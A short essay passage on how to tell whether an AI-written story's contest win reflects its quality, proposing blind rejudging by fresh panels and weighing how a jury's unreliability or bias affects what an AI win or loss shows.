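If both sides accepted careful, well-informed readers as the final authority, they would be disagreeing about whether a closer reading would change the jury's verdict. Organisers could test this by giving new judges the winner and several other finalists, plenty of time, and the best criticisms of every story, without revealing who wrote any of them. If the AI story still came first, inattention would be a poor explanation for its win. If the new judges changed their minds only after learning that a model wrote it, that knowledge would explain the change.

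If a second panel ranked an AI winner lower, the result would be harder to interpret, because the NeurIPS experiments suggest that many human winners would also drop. Organisers would have to rejudge human winners too and see whether AI winners fell further or more often.

If judges are too unreliable for an AI win to count, an AI loss before the same judges should also carry little weight, since a careless jury can overlook an excellent AI story as well as reward a mediocre one. The exception is a jury known to favor something AI does well, such as fluent prose, because that bias makes a win weaker evidence than usual and a loss stronger evidence.
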